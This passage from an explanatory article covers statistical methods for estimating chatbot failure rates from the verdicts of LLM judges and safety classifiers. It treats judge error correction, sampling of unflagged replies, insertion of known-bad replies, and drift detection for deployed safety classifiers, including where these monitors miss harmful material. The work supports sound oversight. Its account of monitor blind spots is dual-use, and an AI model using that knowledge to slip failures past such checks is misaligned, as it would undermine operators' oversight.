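where F is the flagged share, n is the number of replies the judge checked, and m_good and m_bad are the numbers of good and bad replies in the calibration set. The three terms in the numerator come from the limited number of judged replies, the uncertain specificity and the uncertain sensitivity.

Suppose the judge that flagged 3% of a million replies had been tested on 500 good replies and 100 bad ones, and its measured specificity was 0.98. The corrected prevalence of bad replies would be 1.7%, plus or minus 2.1 percentage points. Uncertainty in the specificity accounts for 98% of the variance, so judging ten million replies instead of one million would barely reduce the margin.

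Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a few replies of each kind, such as ten, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In this example, the best division of 600 labels would be about 565 good replies and 35 bad ones, but the margin would still be 2.0 points. When calculating the interval, they also add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary mistake to each group, so that a judge that made no mistakes on 20 replies doesn't count as perfect.

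In simulations with 1,000 judged replies, 200 labelled ones and a judge with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw results almost never did, except at a few values where its two kinds of error cancelled out. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate in 95–99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

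Using the human labels alone may be better than using them to correct a judge's estimate. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, and none would give a more precise corrected estimate than the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini did meet this standard on AlpacaEval, an easier task. By their formula, a check with 90% sensitivity in the running example would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.007%, a fourteenth of the assumed rate, to improve on human labels alone.

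At low prevalence, the usual margin of error can also be wrong. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) examines a survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. Of 3,330 volunteers, 50 tested positive, or 1.5%. In earlier checks, the test had given a false positive for three of 371 samples without antibodies and detected antibodies in 130 of 157 samples that had them. Correcting for these errors gives a prevalence of about 0.8%, but three false positives are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely.

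Different approximate methods gave intervals of 0.2–3.5% and 0–1.9% from the same data. Cai and colleagues instead tried many combinations of sensitivity and specificity that were compatible with the test results. For each possible prevalence, they simulated thousands of surveys and kept the prevalence in the interval if at least one combination could plausibly have produced the real data. This takes much more computing, but the interval is reliable even when errors are few. Their interval included zero, so given the first data on the test, all 50 positives could have been mistakes. A chatbot operator trying to measure a rare fault with a few hundred labelled replies has much the same problem.

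### Making better use of the labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labelled replies only to measure the judge's error rates. If people label a random sample of the same traffic, the labels are also direct evidence of the prevalence. Suppose they label 1,000 random replies from a month in which the judge flagged 3% of all replies.

| Labelled sample | Bad | Good | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 28 | 40 |
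| Not flagged | 8 | 952 | 960 |
| All | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The judge happened to flag 4% of the sample, a slightly higher share than in the whole month. Several methods of combining the two sources produce quite different results.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 20/1,000 | 2.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | (0.03 − 28/980) / (12/20 − 28/980) | 0.25% |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI) | 3% − (4% − 2%) | 1.0% |
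| Efficient estimator | 3% × 12/40 + 97% × 8/960 | 1.7% |

Rogan–Gladen takes the sample's false-alarm rate of 2.9% as exact, so it treats nearly all of the month's flags as false alarms. PPI subtracts the judge's overestimate in the sample from the month's flag rate. The efficient estimator takes the share of bad replies among those flagged (30%) and those not flagged (0.8%) in the sample, and weights them by the number of replies in each group over the whole month. PPI++, a variant of PPI, gives almost the same answer as the efficient estimator. It starts from the sample's prevalence of 2.0% and adjusts for only part of the difference between the judge's flag rates in the month (3%) and the sample (4%), with a smaller adjustment when the judge is less accurate.

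Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, the efficient estimator has the smallest variance of these methods and Rogan–Gladen has a larger variance than PPI. They also compared the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a random 10% of the choices as the labelled sample. The efficient methods gave 90% intervals that were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were nearly useless, at 0.76 to 0.96 wide.

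That comparison doesn't show that the judges were worth using. The labelled samples contained only 41 to 49 choices, but those labels alone would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges were poor at this task, and a good judge should help more. Chen and colleagues also simulated only prevalences from 10% to 90%, so they didn't test the methods on rare failures.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the prevalence, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together make the human labels and the judge's verdicts most probable, considering only error rates within a plausible range. They set that range using the human-labelled replies, so the operator still needs some labelled replies, though in principle the range could come from another source, such as earlier tests of the same judge. With 10 false alarms in 500 good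 replies, the method would allow false-alarm rates between about 1.5% and 3%.

On collections of toxic comments and unsafe model replies, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, about as much as labelling 10% more replies would. Grouping replies by the judge's confidence and estimating the error rates separately for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. But wrong bounds introduce an error that remains however many replies the judge checks. When failures are rare, the bounds on the false-alarm rate matter most. At the prevalence in the running example, a small mistake in those bounds adds 9,999 times as much error as an equal mistake in the bounds on sensitivity.

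### When the error rates don't carry over

All these corrections work only if something measured on the labelled replies also holds for live traffic. The efficient estimator and PPI need the labelled replies to be a random sample of that traffic. Rogan–Gladen needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, so it still works if bad replies are more common among the labelled replies than in live traffic. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, where half the live answers were correct but the share in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

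If an operator can have people label a random sample of this month's replies, the efficient estimator is better. If the labels come from an older set, or one deliberately filled with bad replies, Rogan–Gladen is the safer formula. But the judge's error rates can change too, because some bad replies are harder to catch than others.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of invented refunds but only 10% of wrong delivery dates. If 80% of the bad replies in the calibration set are about refunds and the rest are about delivery dates, its measured sensitivity is 74%. If the proportions are reversed in live traffic, its real sensitivity is 26%. With 1,000 bad replies in a month, the judge would catch 260, and a team that divided by 0.74 would estimate a total of about 350. Nothing in the formula would reveal the mistake. The team could avoid it by measuring sensitivity separately for each kind of fault,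 but it can only do this for the kinds it knows about.

### Reading replies that the check passed

If people read every flagged reply, the operator can estimate the total number of bad replies without knowing the check's specificity. In the running example, reviewers read 1,090 flagged replies and confirm that 90 are bad. Dividing 90 by the check's sensitivity of 90% gives a total of 100 bad replies. The sensitivity is hard to measure, though, because the ten bad replies the check missed are among the 998,910 it passed.

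The most direct test is to read a random sample of the replies that the checks did not flag. If a team reads 3,000 and finds them all good, the failure rate among unflagged replies could still be as high as 0.1% by the rule of three. That would mean about 1,000 missed failures, compared with the 90 caught, so the sensitivity could be as low as 90/1,090, or 8%. The table shows what samples of other sizes would establish if they also contained no failures, and how long they would take to read at two minutes per reply.

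| Unflagged replies read, none bad | Hours of reading | Missed failures still possible | Lowest plausible sensitivity | Chance of a clean sample if 10 were missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 10,000 | 1% | 99.7% |
| 3,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 8% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 47% | 74% |

So reading a random sample of unflagged replies can show that a check isn't missing thousands of failures, but it can't realistically show that the check catches 90% of all failures. It is still the only one of these tests that gives every unflagged reply a chance of being read, including replies with faults nobody has thought of.

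If the check produces scores, the team can use stratified sampling to read more of the replies that came close to being flagged. If eight of the ten missed replies were among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones, reading 3,000 of those would find 2.4 missed replies on average, compared with 0.03 in a random 3,000.

A check's confidence scores are a poor way to find its mistakes when it is confidently wrong. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, compared two ways of recognising harmful exchanges that a safety classifier had passed. One used only the classifier's confidence score, and the other used its internal activations. The method using activations caught more of these exchanges in all 12 comparisons, by 9 to 49 percentage points, because many of the missed exchanges had confident "safe" scores.

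An operator that runs its own classifier could use the activations in the same way to choose which unflagged replies to read. An operator that rents a judge can't see its activations, but could choose replies that a different kind of check flagged. For example, a program that compares refund promises with order records may flag replies that the judge passed with full confidence.

### Inserting replies that are known to be bad

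A team can also measure sensitivity by mixing known bad replies into the check's input, without sending them to users. If the check flags 180 of 200 inserted replies, its sensitivity to them is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. If the inserted replies are representative, the 90 confirmed failures suggest a total of 96 to 106 bad replies, and the 200 insertions give a far more precise estimate of sensitivity than 30,000 random unflagged replies.

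Inserted replies also test the whole system. Ten inserted failures would have shown on the first day that the coffee-ordering chatbot's check couldn't mark a conversation as failed, whatever the judge wrote. They can also show that a program treats unreadable verdicts as passes, or that reviewers close flags without reading them.

The weakness of this method is that the inserted replies may not be representative. Someone has to write or collect them, and people tend to write obvious examples of faults they already know. Suppose there are 100 bad replies, half with familiar faults and half with unfamiliar ones, and the check catches 90% of the first half but only 10% of the second. It would catch 50 bad replies in total, and the team would divide by 0.9 and estimate that there were 56.

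Real examples can be even more misleading if they all came from the check's own flags. The check will flag nearly all of them again, so its sensitivity will look close to 100%. Examples found through customer complaints, reading replies at random or a different check are better. Model-written bad replies don't solve the problem either, since Xun and colleagues found that they can look very unlike real ones.

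A reasonable compromise is to take good replies the chatbot actually sent and change one fact in each, such as turning "30 days" into "90 days". The rest of the reply keeps the chatbot's usual style and length. The judge should receive the real conversation and records along with the altered reply, because a reply about an order that doesn't exist would be too easy to catch. The team should also submit the unaltered version. If the judge flags both, it hasn't detected the change.

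### Why a calibration expires

A calibration set describes a particular chatbot, judge, policy and group of users at one time. A new chatbot model may make different mistakes, and a provider may update the judge's model. The operator's repairs also change the check's error rates. Suppose a check catches 90 of a chatbot's 100 failures each month, and the team fixes the causes of 80 of those 90. The check now catches 10 of the 20 remaining failures, so its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 50%, even though the chatbot is much better.

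Labelling new replies continually is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to detect change without labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. The method finds the cutoff at which the share of scores below it differs most between the two sets. For example, if 90% of the earlier scores but only 60% of the recent ones are below 0.2, the gap at 0.2 is 30 percentage points. The method raises an alarm when the largest gap exceeds a threshold, which Leong set using streams with no change.

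Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of change, such as paraphrased harmful requests and text in mixed languages. Each test used a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. The alarm sounded in every test, but Leong counted only 694 (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other 106, the alarm had sounded before the change or on a matching stream with no change. With the shorter window, valid alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

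This test was easy in one respect, because the stream switched almost entirely from harmless prompts to harmful ones. In a simulation where only some of the new traffic was different, the method detected the change reliably only when the different prompts made up 20% of that traffic. A method that adds up small deviations over time (CUSUM) could detect a share of 4%, but needed about 930 prompts. If the failures in the running example rose tenfold, they would still be only 0.1% of replies, so a monitor of this kind would probably miss the increase.

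Alarms can also be false, and the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong mixed ordinary prompts from several sources, including code and creative writing. A sudden run of questions about Christmas deliveries could easily set off such an alarm at a shop, even if the judge handles them perfectly. Leong acknowledges that the tests measured changes in the scores, not whether the classifiers had become less accurate.

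### Tracking agreement with a written policy

Sandoval and Topcu try to track a classifier's accuracy more directly, meaning how often its verdicts agree with the operator's written policy. They train two linear probes on the classifier's activations, using examples labelled according to the policy. One probe estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. If a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it. The system needs no new labels until the estimates start to indicate unusually many errors, at which point it raises an alarm.

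Reversing verdicts increased agreement with the policy for all three classifiers on both datasets. With Llama Guard 3 on one dataset, agreement rose from 86.4% to 92.6%, and the system caught 70% of the unsafe material that the classifier had passed. But the false-alarm rate also rose, from 4.9% to 8.0%, which would mean about 80,000 false alarms a month in the running example. GPT-5-Nano assigned the labels by applying the policy, though its labels agreed well with human ones.

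To test the alarms, the researchers gradually added a category of harmful material that the probes hadn't seen. The probes raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of the traffic. A simple comparison of scores, similar to Leong's, also detected the change in all 100 runs, at 13.4%. It raised no false alarms in 90 streams without a change, while the probes raised 14. For an operator who only needs an alarm, the simpler method seems just as good.

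The probes are more useful after an alarm, because the system can retrain them without changing the classifier. In the tests, it collected 300 labels for each round of retraining, for up to four rounds, and used another 300 to test the result. It accepted an update if the share of unsafe material caught and the false-alarm rate were each no more than five percentage points worse than before the change. Retraining succeeded in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels.

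That figure probably overstates how much was repaired. In 35 of the 79 cases, the updated probe didn't catch a larger share of unsafe material than the old one. The test with 300 labels also had a standard error of 3 to 7 percentage points for that share, so a five-point tolerance could pass a bad update or reject a good one. When the researchers removed the limit on labels, 13 cases still failed after using all the suitable examples in the dataset.

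### What to label again, and when

If only the judge changed, the old human labels are still correct, and running the new judge on 1,000 stored replies costs about $4 at the Sonnet 5.5 price used earlier. When the chatbot itself is new, people need to label a sample of its replies, because the old replies don't contain its mistakes.

| What changed | What to do before using the old error rates again |
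|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt | Run the new judge on the existing calibration set |
| The operator's policy | Relabel the stored replies that the new rule affects, then run the judge on them |
| The chatbot's model, system prompt or documents | Label new replies, both flagged and unflagged |
| Users or topics, according to an alarm | Label replies from the days around the alarm, and keep some of them for testing any repair |
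| Nothing that anyone knows of | Label a small random sample every month |

After an alarm, the team should first look at the replies whose scores became more common. If these are all good replies about Christmas deliveries, it can add them to the reference set and carry on. If some are bad, it should label enough of them to measure sensitivity for that kind of fault separately. Fifty known bad replies are enough to notice a large drop. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, the check will flag about 35 of them instead of about 45.

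Monthly labelling matters because alarms can stop working. When Sandoval and Topcu added several harmful categories one after another, they updated the monitor's reference for normal traffic after each repair. In two of five sequences, a later category raised no alarm because the reference traffic already contained so much similar material. The system collected labels only after an alarm, so nobody could tell whether the classifier was handling the new category well.

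In the running example, reviewers could each month read all 1,090 flagged replies, 300 unflagged replies with high scores and 300 chosen at random, and insert 100 altered replies. The reading would take about 56 hours. The 300 random replies would almost never include one of the ten missed failures, but they could reveal a new fault that affects one reply in a hundred and that the check wasn't designed to catch.
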